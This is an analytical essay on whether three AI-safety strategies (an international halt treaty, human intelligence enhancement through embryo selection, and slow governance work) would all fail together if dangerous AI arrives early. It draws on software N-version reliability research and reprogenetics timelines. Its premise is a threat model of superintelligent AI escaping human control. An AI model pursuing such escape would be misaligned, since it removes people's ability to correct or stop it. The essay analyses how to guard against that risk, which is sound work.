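# Do AI safety bets that need years of lead time fail together?

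## What are the three bets, and why might they fail together?

Some people who fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control also doubt that engineers will learn to make it safe in time. They look to three other efforts: a campaign for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, research on making people more intelligent, and the building of laws and institutions to govern AI. All three seem to need years before they reduce the danger at all, so they could all fail together if dangerous AI arrives early.

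Suppose a donor splits a fund equally among a halt campaign, an enhancement laboratory and a governance institute. The donor reasons that politics might block the treaty, the biology might prove too difficult, or the institute's proposals might stall in committee, but that all three efforts are unlikely to fail at once. Then dangerous AI arrives in four years. By then the campaign has won over some legislators but has no treaty. The laboratory has good results in cells, but even a child conceived in its first year would still be a toddler. The institute's best recruits are in their second government job and too junior to decide anything. Each effort was going about as well as anyone could have asked. Splitting the fund protected the donor against trouble in any one field, but not against dangerous AI arriving before all three efforts could finish.

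### Why people turn to these bets

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to pursue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that substantially surpasses humanity at everything of strategic importance. People probably could not correct or switch off a superintelligence that was working against them, so they would have to get alignment right before building one.

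The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is an example of how people come to look beyond alignment research. Its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that greater intelligence does not bring greater morality. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. That year its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told a US Senate forum that a large research effort, plausibly lasting generations, would eventually solve alignment, but that time seemed to be running short.

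If both halves of that statement are true, alignment may take generations and researchers may have only years to do it. The three bets aim to close that gap through more time, much abler researchers, or governments and companies that can refuse to build what they cannot control, because working harder on alignment will not be enough.

Plenty of people reject the premise, some of them close to MIRI. In a footnote to the institute's announcement, Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, disagreed and said that research was still its comparative advantage in the medium to long term. A reader replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which is too few to show that the problem is out of reach, and that a solution within ten years seemed possible. Someone who agrees with that reader can make a fourth bet, on technical research, and needs the other three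 less. MIRI itself said that the policy efforts it was turning to seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work.

### The three bets

A *halt* is a verified international stop to the development of more capable general AI. MIRI campaigns for one, and ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a treaty drafted for MIRI that would begin with the United States and China. It relies mainly on controlling hardware, which comes from a handful of companies and is easier to monitor than software. Under the terms in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the signatories would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about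 $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities and forbid any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025 companies had already trained about 30 models with over ten times that amount. The signatories would also restrict research on training methods that need less computation, because each advance lets a smaller and more easily hidden cluster produce a dangerous system.

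A halt alone does not make AI safe. MIRI describes it as breathing room, in which countries can coordinate, protect critical infrastructure and pay for research on the safe design of superhuman minds. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, think reaching the necessary understanding could take decades, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their own favoured plan. A *slowdown*, in which development continues at a reduced pace, is a weaker form of a halt. Heads of leading AI companies called for one in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #81* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter. Such a call is welcome news for the campaign, but it does not commit anyone to inspections.

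*Human intelligence enhancement* means using biology or technology to make adults or future children much better at thinking. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on enhancing future children. According to Mother Jones (2026), he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to build a case for editing the genes of human embryos, in the hope that some of the resulting people will understand advanced AI well enough to keep its goals compatible with human survival. Embryo editing is one form of *reprogenetics*, reproductive technology that lets parents choose or change their future children's genes.

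In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that cleverer people might succeed where today's researchers have not. Scientists mostly find their mistakes when an experiment goes wrong, and alchemists went on fooling themselves because they lacked the skill to tell a real method of making gold from an imaginary one. Chemistry can tolerate such mistakes, but a mistaken theory about superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Researchers would need to know beforehand whether their theory was sound, roughly as Einstein reached general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare it with clocks on satellites. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might catch their own rationalisations and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Yudkowsky and Soares reject having AI do the research instead,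 because an AI able to solve alignment would already be clever enough to be dangerous. Enhanced humans, by contrast, would still have human brains and ordinary human motives.

If this bet succeeds, people with enhanced intelligence solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, and they grant that a group of enhanced people might try to seize power. Another objection is that some enhanced people would build dangerous AI themselves. Benson-Tilsen addresses this in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, another name for enhancement.

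*Slow governance work* covers the laws, institutions, research fields and careers that take years to gain influence over AI. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI do much of it. They study how governments might regulate AI, advise officials, and train people who may hold senior posts a decade later. Other governance work, such as writing safety rules as an employee of an AI company, can have an effect within months. The slow work succeeds if, when a dangerous system is close, the people in charge have the legal power to stop it, enough information to see the danger, and staff who can tell a sound safety test from a poor one.

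This work overlaps with the campaign for a halt. Barnett and Scher use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand, and they argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want that ability to exist. Their agenda lists roughly 400 research questions, including how governments could monitor the chips they know about and what an emergency plan should contain. A governance institute could spend years on such questions without campaigning for a treaty, but a treaty would be hard to enforce without the answers. The donor's first and third gifts are therefore connected by more than the date.

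### Deadlines, lead times and shared failure

Nobody knows when AI powerful enough to transform or take over the world will arrive. A person's *timelines* are their probability distribution over the date. People often quote a single figure instead, and the figures differ even among colleagues. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median expected wait was nine years, and one researcher expected 52.

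The *deadline*, T, is the unknown date after which a given bet can no longer help because such AI has arrived. Some forecasters describe it with a *hazard rate*, the chance that the deadline falls in a particular year if it has not come before then. The *lead time*, L, is the number of years a bet needs from now until it can reduce the risk. If T is also counted in years from now, a bet can help only if L is smaller than T. Even then it may fail, since governments can sign a treaty in time and enforce it badly.

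A *long future* for a bet is a possible world in which the deadline comes after the bet's lead time has passed, and a *short future* is one in which it comes before. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty needs eight years and reprogenetics needs twenty-five. A deadline in year twelve is then a long future for the treaty, which has been in force for four years, and a short future for reprogenetics, because the enhanced children are still in primary school. For the donor described at the start, a deadline in year four was a short future for everything in the fund.

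Bets show *correlated failure* when they fail together more often than they would if their outcomes were independent. A *common cause* is one condition that defeats several bets at once, in this case an early deadline. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much correlated failure can matter for alignment techniques. In a hypothetical case, ten techniques each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and any one that works is enough for safety. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques fail in exactly the same conditions, all ten fail together one time in ten, the same as if there were only one technique.

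The three bets fall somewhere between those extremes. The Senate can reject a treaty without affecting work on cell cultures, so the bets can fail separately if there is plenty of time. The donor's reasoning has some force in that case, but it no longer holds if time is short.

A *hedge* is a bet that tends to succeed when the others fail. Giving to a second enhancement laboratory that uses a different technique would protect the donor if the first hit a technical dead end, but not if the deadline came early, because both laboratories would still be waiting for children to grow up. An emergency plan that AI companies could adopt in six months might hedge against an early deadline.

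Little has been written on this worry as a single topic. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier dedicated work on shared failures even among alignment techniques, a much more crowded field. Parts of the worry are discussed in several debates that seldom refer to each other. Supporters and critics of reprogenetics argue over whether AI will come too soon for it to help. People choosing careers in AI safety argue over which timelines to plan for. Treaty designers ask what a halt would require and what should happen while it lasts.

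### A shared dependency and a poor mix

The claim that these bets all need time is a factual one, about how fast diplomats, embryologists and civil servants can work and how soon dangerous AI will come. It doesn't by itself show that this is a bad set of bets, because that also depends on what else the money could have bought.

Two donors could agree on every lead time and on the chance of every deadline, and still disagree about whether the original three-way split was a mistake. Suppose one thinks that nothing anyone could fund today would help if dangerous AI came in four years. It makes sense for this donor to fund things that work in longer futures, even though they all fail together in the short one. The other believes that emergency measures at AI companies would cut the risk substantially even in four years. This donor has a hedge available and should be uneasy about leaving it unfunded.

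One of the bets can also change the odds for the others. Yudkowsky and Soares favour enhancement but say it is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032. They think it cannot run alongside AI development. The AI companies must shut down first, and then a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment. If they are right, the donor has not bought three separate chances of success, because a successful halt would also give the laboratory, and perhaps the institute, more time. If the halt fails, both have only as long as the AI companies happen to take.

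## What does it cost when bets share a cause of failure?

Two probabilities are enough to quantify the donor's problem. Let q be the chance that the deadline comes after the lead time has passed, and let p be the chance that a bet succeeds if it has that time. A bet that needs the time can't succeed without it, so its overall chance of success is q × p.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all the bets have the same lead time and the same p, and that one success is enough to avert disaster. Suppose also that when there is enough time the bets succeed or fail independently, and that no bet can move the deadline. (A successful halt would move it, so this last assumption is the most artificial.)

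### Three good bets and one deadline

If there is a 40% chance of enough time (q = 0.4) and each bet then has a 50% chance of working (p = 0.5), each bet alone has a 20% chance of success. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts.

Three such bets share a deadline. In 60% of cases it comes too early and they all fail. In the other 40%, each bet independently fails half the time, so all three fail one time in eight and at least one succeeds seven times in eight. The overall chance of at least one success is 0.4 × 0.875 = 35%. Each bet fails 80% of the time overall, so a donor who treats the three as independent will calculate that they all fail 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time and that at least one succeeds 48.8% of the time. That donor is right about each bet's chance of success but overestimates the chance of at least one success by almost 14 percentage points.

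For any number of bets, n, the chance that at least one succeeds is

q × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

Adding bets raises only the part in square brackets, which can't exceed 1, so the total can't exceed 40%. A fourth bet raises the total from 35% to 37.5%, and a fifth raises it to about 38.8%. The fourth bet would succeed 20% of the time, like the others, but in seven out of eight of those cases at least one of the first three would have succeeded anyway.

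Diversifying a stock portfolio has the same limit. Markowitz wrote in *Portfolio Selection* (1952) that "diversification cannot eliminate all variance", because the returns on different securities are too closely related. Sixty railway shares are a less diversified holding than the same sum spread over railways, utilities, mines and factories, since firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. In *Markowitz Revisited* (1976) he called the limit the "law of the average covariance". Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. As an investor spreads money over more companies, the swings peculiar to each company cancel out, and the variance of the whole holding falls towards the average covariance between pairs of shares, but no further. A donor wants at least one success rather than lower variance, but adding more bets of the same kind soon stops helping the donor too.

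Suppose the third bet is replaced with one that also succeeds 20% of the time, but only in short futures. Those make up 60% of cases, so the new bet has to work in a third of them. The two remaining bets produce at least one success in 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of cases. The new bet never succeeds in the same future as either of them, so its 20% adds to their 30%, for a total of 50%. This is slightly better than the 48.8% from three independent bets, which sometimes succeed together when one success would have been enough.

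The original third bet raised the total only from 30% to 35%, so a bet on short futures would be a better choice even if its overall chance of success were 6%, less than a third of the original's. Making the original more reliable would be a poor substitute, because even if it were certain to work given enough time, the total would be only 40%.

Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer an alignment technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over one that fails less often but in the same conditions. With these figures, the case for that preference is overwhelming, but it assumes that a bet on short futures with a 6% chance exists, which the arithmetic doesn't establish.

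### The same 20% can mean different things

People tend to give one overall figure for a bet, such as "the treaty has a one-in-five chance". That figure doesn't show how much of the risk the bets share, which is what the donor most needs to know. Three advisers could all put each bet at 20% for different reasons. The first is sure there will be enough time but thinks each bet is difficult (q = 1, p = 0.2), so three bets have a 48.8% chance of producing at least one success. The second uses the figures above (q = 0.4, p = 0.5) and gets 35%. The third thinks any of the bets would certainly work given enough time, but puts the chance of enough time at only 20% (q = 0.2, p = 1). The three bets then all succeed or all fail, so the chance stays at 20%.

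The advisers agree on how likely each bet is to succeed, but their estimates for the set differ by a factor of more than two. An outsider would miss this disagreement by asking only about each bet's chance of success. To find it, the outsider would have to ask separately how likely it is that there will be enough time, and how likely each bet is to work if there is.

### Long shots lose much less

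A shared deadline matters much less if the bets are unlikely to work even with plenty of time. If q stays at 0.4 and p falls to 0.1, each bet succeeds 4% of the time. The chance that at least one of three bets succeeds is then 10.8% if they share a deadline and 11.5% if they are independent, a difference of less than one percentage point. Replacing one of the three shared-deadline bets with an equally good bet on short futures raises the chance to 11.6%.

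| Chance of success given time (p), with q = 0.4 | One bet | Three bets, shared deadline | Three independent bets | Two bets and one for short futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 10.8% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% | 48.8% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 40.0% | 73.8% | 75.6% |

With two bets, for example, the chance that at least one succeeds is the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both succeed, because the sum counts that outcome twice. A shared deadline changes the chance that both succeed but leaves the separate chances the same.

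If the bets share a deadline, both succeed when there is enough time and both then work, which has probability q × p². If they were independent, both would succeed with probability (qp)² = q²p². The difference is

qp² − q²p² = p²q(1 − q).

This is how much the shared deadline lowers the chance that at least one of two bets succeeds. With q = 0.4 and p = 0.5, the reduction is 0.25 × 0.24, or 6 percentage points. With p = 0.1, it is 0.01 × 0.24, or about a quarter of a point. Making each bet five times less likely to work makes the reduction twenty-five times smaller, because it comes entirely from cases where both bets succeed, which are rare when each bet is unlikely to work.

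A donor may care more about the proportion lost than about the number of points. Dividing the loss by the sum of the two separate chances, 2qp, gives p(1 − q)/2, which is 15% in the first case and 3% in the second. This proportion grows as time gets scarcer, so a donor who thinks dangerous AI is near loses a larger share of a smaller total.

So a shared deadline matters a lot for bets that would probably work given enough time, but little for long shots. With long shots, the first priority is to find better ones. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 for one of the three bets raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 10.8% to 14.1%, while removing the shared deadline would raise it only to 11.5%. MIRI describes its own policy efforts as very unlikely to save us, which suggests a low p. Someone who takes that view of all three bets has little reason to worry about them failing together. An optimist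 about treaties and embryology has much more reason to worry.

A donor with three long shots can mostly ignore their shared deadline, but a foundation choosing a field's twentieth cannot. Suppose a field funds twenty bets, each with a 10% chance of working given enough time (p = 0.1). At least one would succeed 55.8% of the time if the bets were independent, but only 35.1% of the time with a shared deadline. Given enough time, at least one of the twenty is 88% likely to work, so the main obstacle is time.

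### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers worked out the general theory of this problem in the 1980s while studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions at once and accepts the majority answer. Its advocates hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would make unrelated mistakes. Two programs that each failed once in a thousand uses would then fail together only once in a million.

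In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, at NASA's Langley Research Center, showed why that hope was mistaken. They imagined choosing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given task. For each possible input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it. θ is low for easy inputs, which nearly every program handles, and high for inputs that contain a trap.

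Choose two programs independently and give both the input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so they both fail with probability θ(x)². For any particular input, then, the programs really do fail independently. But a user doesn't know which input will come next. To find how often both programs fail in use, one has to average θ² over all the inputs, which gives

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E is the average, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term on the right is what an engineer would calculate by assuming the programs fail independently. The second term is the error in that calculation. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

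Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. Someone picks the condition at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if their results were independent. Neither coin influences the other, but a tail on one makes it more likely that the second condition holds, and therefore that the other coin also lands tails.

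The theory applies to the three bets if each bet is treated as a program and the deadline as an input. An early deadline is a hard input, on which every bet fails. With q = 0.4 and p = 0.5, θ is 1 in short futures and 0.5 in long ones, so its average is 0.8. If two bets failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.8² = 0.64. Because they share a deadline, the probability is instead the average of θ², which is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70. The difference of 0.06 is the variance of θ, which equals p²q(1 − q) in this model. Counting double successes gave the same six points.

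Eckhardt and Lee stress that the trouble comes from variance in θ, not from a high rate of failure. If the bets were equally difficult whatever the deadline, θ would be constant and their failures would be independent, however often they failed.

The error from assuming independence can be very large when each program is good. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and the average program fails twice in ten thousand uses. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. Because the programs share hard inputs, it takes seventeen. In another illustration, no number of versions can bring the failure rate below five in a million, because at least half of all programmers would get certain inputs wrong, and adding versions cannot produce a correct majority on those inputs. The 40%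 ceiling on the bets has a similar origin, but the bets need one success rather than a majority, so only the futures in which every bet fails set the limit.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a worked example in which one program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, more than a hundred times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently. For the donor's two bets, the true rate of joint failure was 70%, compared with 64% if they had been independent. The ratio is much larger for the software because each program nearly always works, so two would rarely fail together without a shared cause. Most people who place the three bets don't think any of them is that reliable.

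### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program from the same specification, with strict instructions not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each student's program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not weed out mistakes the students had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

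Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The gap was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

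About half the faults that Knight and Leveson found appeared in two or more programs, and a preliminary analysis showed that the shared faults occurred at both universities. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie in a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. These answers fit the theory's assumption that some parts of a problem are harder for nearly everyone.

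Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in the original paper that the experiment covered one small program and that most of the students had less than a year of outside experience, and they did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that in the experiment's own data, systems in which three of the programs voted were on average about ten times as reliable as a single program.

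The result has also held up with AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave agents the same specification, using 23 models and three programming languages, and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many had made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that could be compared, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

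Voting also helped here, cutting the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a group made, but it couldn't help when two members failed on the same input. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly limited benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five AI-written programs brought less than half of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model had written them all.

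The experiments give a donor reason not to judge whether bets are independent by how different they look. Using two universities or three programming languages did not make the errors independent, because the difficulty lay in the problem everyone had to solve. A treaty campaign and a cell biology laboratory look even more different, but both would struggle with an early deadline.

### When different methods help

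Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same way, so that a single θ describes them all. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They supposed that a manager could make one team use method A and another use method B, with different languages or different kinds of testing, for instance. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the chance that both programs fail is

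E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The bet on short futures is an example of this. The ordinary bet is certain to fail when the deadline is early, and the short-futures bet that replaces it is certain to fail when the deadline is late. Each fails 80% of the time overall. If they were independent, both would fail 64% of the time, but their covariance is −0.04, so both fail only 60% of the time.

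Littlewood and colleagues doubted that engineers could make much practical use of a negative covariance. They found one in an experiment with seeded errors, but they called that case contrived and saw no way to justify assuming one in a real project. The donor may be better placed, because it is much easier to tell in advance that a six-month plan doesn't depend on children growing up first than to predict which inputs will confuse a Pascal programmer.

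A method that is merely different helps less, because any two bets that are both more likely to succeed with a later deadline have positive covariance. Suppose the chance of enough time is 60% for a treaty and 20% for reprogenetics, with p = 0.5 for both. The treaty alone succeeds 30% of the time and reprogenetics 10%. If they were independent, at least one would succeed 37% of the time. But whenever there is enough time for reprogenetics, there is also enough for the treaty, so the true figure is 35%. This loss is smaller than the one for two bets with q = 0.4, but it remains despite the different lead times.

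In Littlewood and Miller's theory, if the methods are equally good on average and one success is enough, it is still better to spread the versions evenly over the methods than to concentrate on one. With five versions and three methods, two of A, two of B and one of C is better than three, one and one. The donor's three-way split therefore makes sense as protection against a dead end in diplomacy or in biology. But the rule assumes equal quality. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a manager who picks a much less reliable second method only because it differs from the first can end up with a worse system. A donor so worried about early deadlines that they accept almost any fast-acting project could make the same mistake. When p was 0.5, a bet on short futures needed an overall chance of only 5% to match the third ordinary bet, a quarter of that bet's 20%. When p is 0.1, it has to be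 nearly as good as the bet it replaces, with a chance of 3.2% against 4%.

### One deadline and no repeated trials

The comparison with software is weakest on measurement. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had 27 programs, a million inputs and a reference program that supplied the right answers. The deadline will come only once, so nobody can measure how often the treaty and the laboratory would fail together.

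Engineers face a milder form of this difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues say that θ is unlikely to be measurable for a new project, since measuring it would take many independently written programs that nobody is going to pay for. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. But an engineer can at least test the finished system for a while. The donor has to choose q and p by judgement, and experience will hardly correct those estimates. For example, dangerous AI arriving in year four would be consistent with every value of q except 1.

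The 35% figure is also an average of two very different chances of success, zero in a short future and 87.5% in a long one. The donor will face only one of them. The average is still the right guide for someone who has to decide before knowing which it will be, but it is less reassuring than it would be for a company running the same software every day, where good and bad luck average out over many runs.

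A donor who can't decide whether q is 0.2 or 0.6 can use the average, 0.4, because the formula multiplies q by something that doesn't depend on q. The donor can't do the same with p. Suppose the donor thinks p is either 0.1 for all three bets or 0.9 for all three, with equal probability, perhaps because everything depends on how competent people prove to be in a crisis. With q at 0.4, using the average p of 0.5 gives a 35% chance of at least one success, but the correct figure is about 25%. Shared uncertainty about the bets acts as another common cause, on top of the deadline.

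Finally, q depends on a bet's lead time as much as on anyone's timelines. Suppose a donor thinks the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next thirty years. A bet that needs eighteen years has q = 0.4, and one that needs nine years has q = 0.7. If all three bets needed only nine years, with p still at 0.5, the chance of at least one success would rise from 35% to 61%. That is a larger gain than the donor would get from adding any number of eighteen-year bets, or from the 20% bet on short futures.

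## How long would human intelligence enhancement take to help?

Enhancement has the least flexible lead time of the three bets, because the best-understood version changes the genes of future children, who then have to grow up and learn a field. Even with generous funding, it would take roughly 25 to 35 years before any of them did useful research on alignment, and they would need more years to finish it. Enhanced adults could start work straight away, but nobody yet knows how to make existing adults more intelligent.

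### From a cell to a researcher

Reprogenetics begins with data on which genes affect intelligence. Geneticists compare many people's genomes with their test results, then add up the small effects of many variants to give each genome a *polygenic score*. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) considers this step solved well enough. Existing scores explain more than 12% of the variance in IQ, so the correlation between score and IQ is a little over one third. Raising a genome's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise IQ by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

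The next step is to obtain such a genome. Parents can already do a weak version of this by paying a company to rank their IVF embryos by polygenic score, then choosing one. According to GeneSmith and kman's *How to Make Superbabies* (2025), the best of ten embryos would have an expected IQ about 6 points above the parents' average. The best of 500 would be only about 12 points above it, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Making 500 edits to one embryo might add 50 points, but today an embryo can tolerate perhaps five edits, because the editing has to happen within about a day and too many editors at once kill the cell.

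Stem cells would remove that limit. They multiply in a dish, so a laboratory could make a few edits, discard the damaged cells, copy a good one and start again. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in methods that select genes without editing them. One method would repeatedly put cells through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's genes to make eggs or sperm, and keep the best results each time. He estimates very roughly that this would cost $100,000 and take a few months, once someone works out how to trigger meiosis in cells that can keep growing in culture.

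The hardest step is turning the chosen cell into a healthy baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks that help determine which genes an embryo switches on, and a stem cell has the wrong ones. Pet cloning has the same problem, and in its early days a laboratory might make hundreds of embryos to get one or a few healthy animals, as Benson-Tilsen told a reader of his *FAQ* (2026), a reply to people who think AI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help. The most obvious remedy is *in vitro gametogenesis*, which means making the cell develop into an egg or sperm in the laboratory so that it acquires the right marks on the way.

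In 2016 the biologist Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into usable eggs, and the resulting pups lived normal lifespans and had healthy pups of their own. Ten years later, researchers are about halfway to doing the same with human cells. Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) describes turning blood cells into stem cells and growing them into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. The company has not yet grown those eggs to maturity.

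Research on growing human sperm has reached a similar point. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania mixed human cells with supporting cells from developing mouse testes and transplanted the mixture into live mice. Some of the human cells began meiosis, according to the European Animal Research Association's notice *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. But after six months, most had stopped at an early stage and none had become mature sperm, Wen Lele (2026) reported in *实验室培养精子* ("Growing sperm in the laboratory"). Kotaro Sasaki, who led the work, suspects that human cells need more than mouse tissue can provide. His colleague Eoin Whelan said that clinical use was still a long way off.

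How long these problems will take to solve depends partly on money. In a comment on his own *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong form of the technology in five to ten years. That estimate covers the technical work, and he expected regulators to add further delay and parents to adopt the technology slowly at first. Many countries forbid heritable gene editing, and one reader of the *FAQ* pointed out that professional societies want a ten-year moratorium. Benson-Tilsen replied that a main justification for the bans is that today's gene editors are unsafe, which applies less to selection, but he doesn't know whether governments would extend the bans.

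The children then have to grow up, for which Benson-Tilsen allows at least 15 or 20 years. A reader of his *New cause area* (2026) thought an enhanced person born today would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. Adding a pregnancy and five to ten years of laboratory work to the reader's figure gives 26 to 36 years.

Money could shorten the laboratory work and pay for better data linking genes to intelligence. AI could help too, and the company Conception already uses deep-learning models to check its cells against an atlas of the human ovary. But AI can't shorten a pregnancy, and it can do little to speed up childhood beyond providing a better tutor. A few prodigies might contribute at sixteen. AI good enough to finish the biology in a year or two would probably also mean that the deadline was close.

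### How much cleverer would the children be?

In 2024 Benson-Tilsen wanted many people seven standard deviations above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 205, because he thought AI safety would need philosophical ability that nobody alive has. By 2026 he had lowered his aim to letting parents who wished to do so safely have children with an average expected IQ of about 175. He now doubts that anyone could safely reach 220. Under the 50-point estimate, a child of average parents would reach 150, so a child would need parents with IQs around 125 to reach 175.

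All these estimates assume that the effects of genes add up. A critic of the *FAQ* called this "a grave error". Researchers have measured the small effect of each variant separately, in people with an ordinary mixture of helpful and harmful variants. Hundreds of helpful variants in one person might interfere with one another or have side effects that nobody has seen, and finding out would take decades.

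Benson-Tilsen replied that polygenic scores for intelligence hold up in comparisons between siblings, which rules out many false associations, and that their effects look linear up to about two standard deviations. He has no data beyond that, but he argues that one-in-a-million geniuses exist, and that it would be odd if genetic effects stopped adding up just above the normal range while upbringing and luck kept helping. He describes this argument as unfinished. GeneSmith and kman point to chickens, whose weight breeders have raised by about 40 standard deviations, mostly by combining variants that already existed. This shows how far selection can go, but modern broilers are unhealthy, and the breeders had many generations in which to notice their mistakes.

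This dispute affects the lead time as well as the size of the benefit. Benson-Tilsen thinks reprogenetics doesn't need a full trial, because billions of people already carry the relevant variants in different combinations. Someone less sure would want to watch a cautiously enhanced generation reach adulthood before attempting a bolder change. One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected this and guessed that useful enhancement would take about 50 years, but admitted to not having looked into it. Benson-Tilsen's argument is persuasive for a gain of 20 or 30 IQ points, because most of the children would still be in a range that many people already occupy. It is weaker for an average IQ of 175, because so few people have ever had one that high. A careful society might therefore wait for a modestly enhanced generation to grow up first, which would add a second childhood to the lead time.

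A high IQ may not be enough, either. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment also requires wisdom, persistence and sound judgement, which nobody can measure well enough to select for. He proposes making enhancement available to so many families that some of the children will have those qualities by chance, which would take more than the first few dozen births.

### Why adults might take decades too

Benson-Tilsen doubts that enhancing adults would be any faster than reprogenetics without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Working with adults might save time because a volunteer can consent, may already be an expert on alignment, and can show within a year or so whether a treatment has worked. He agrees that a faster method would be better, and says he would probably leave reprogenetics to join an effort of that scale if one existed.

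His main reason is that nobody has a method with a good chance of working. Gene editing would have to reach a vast number of cells behind the skull and the blood-brain barrier, and current editors damage DNA. Many of the relevant genes have also already had their effect by adulthood. His optimistic estimate is that gene editing could raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at most. Transplanting more than 100 million new neurons would involve risky surgery, and biologists can't yet grow good enough neurons to transplant. A general objection to drugs, which he calls Algernon's law, is that evolution would probably have already made any simple change to the brain that raised intelligence without drawbacks.

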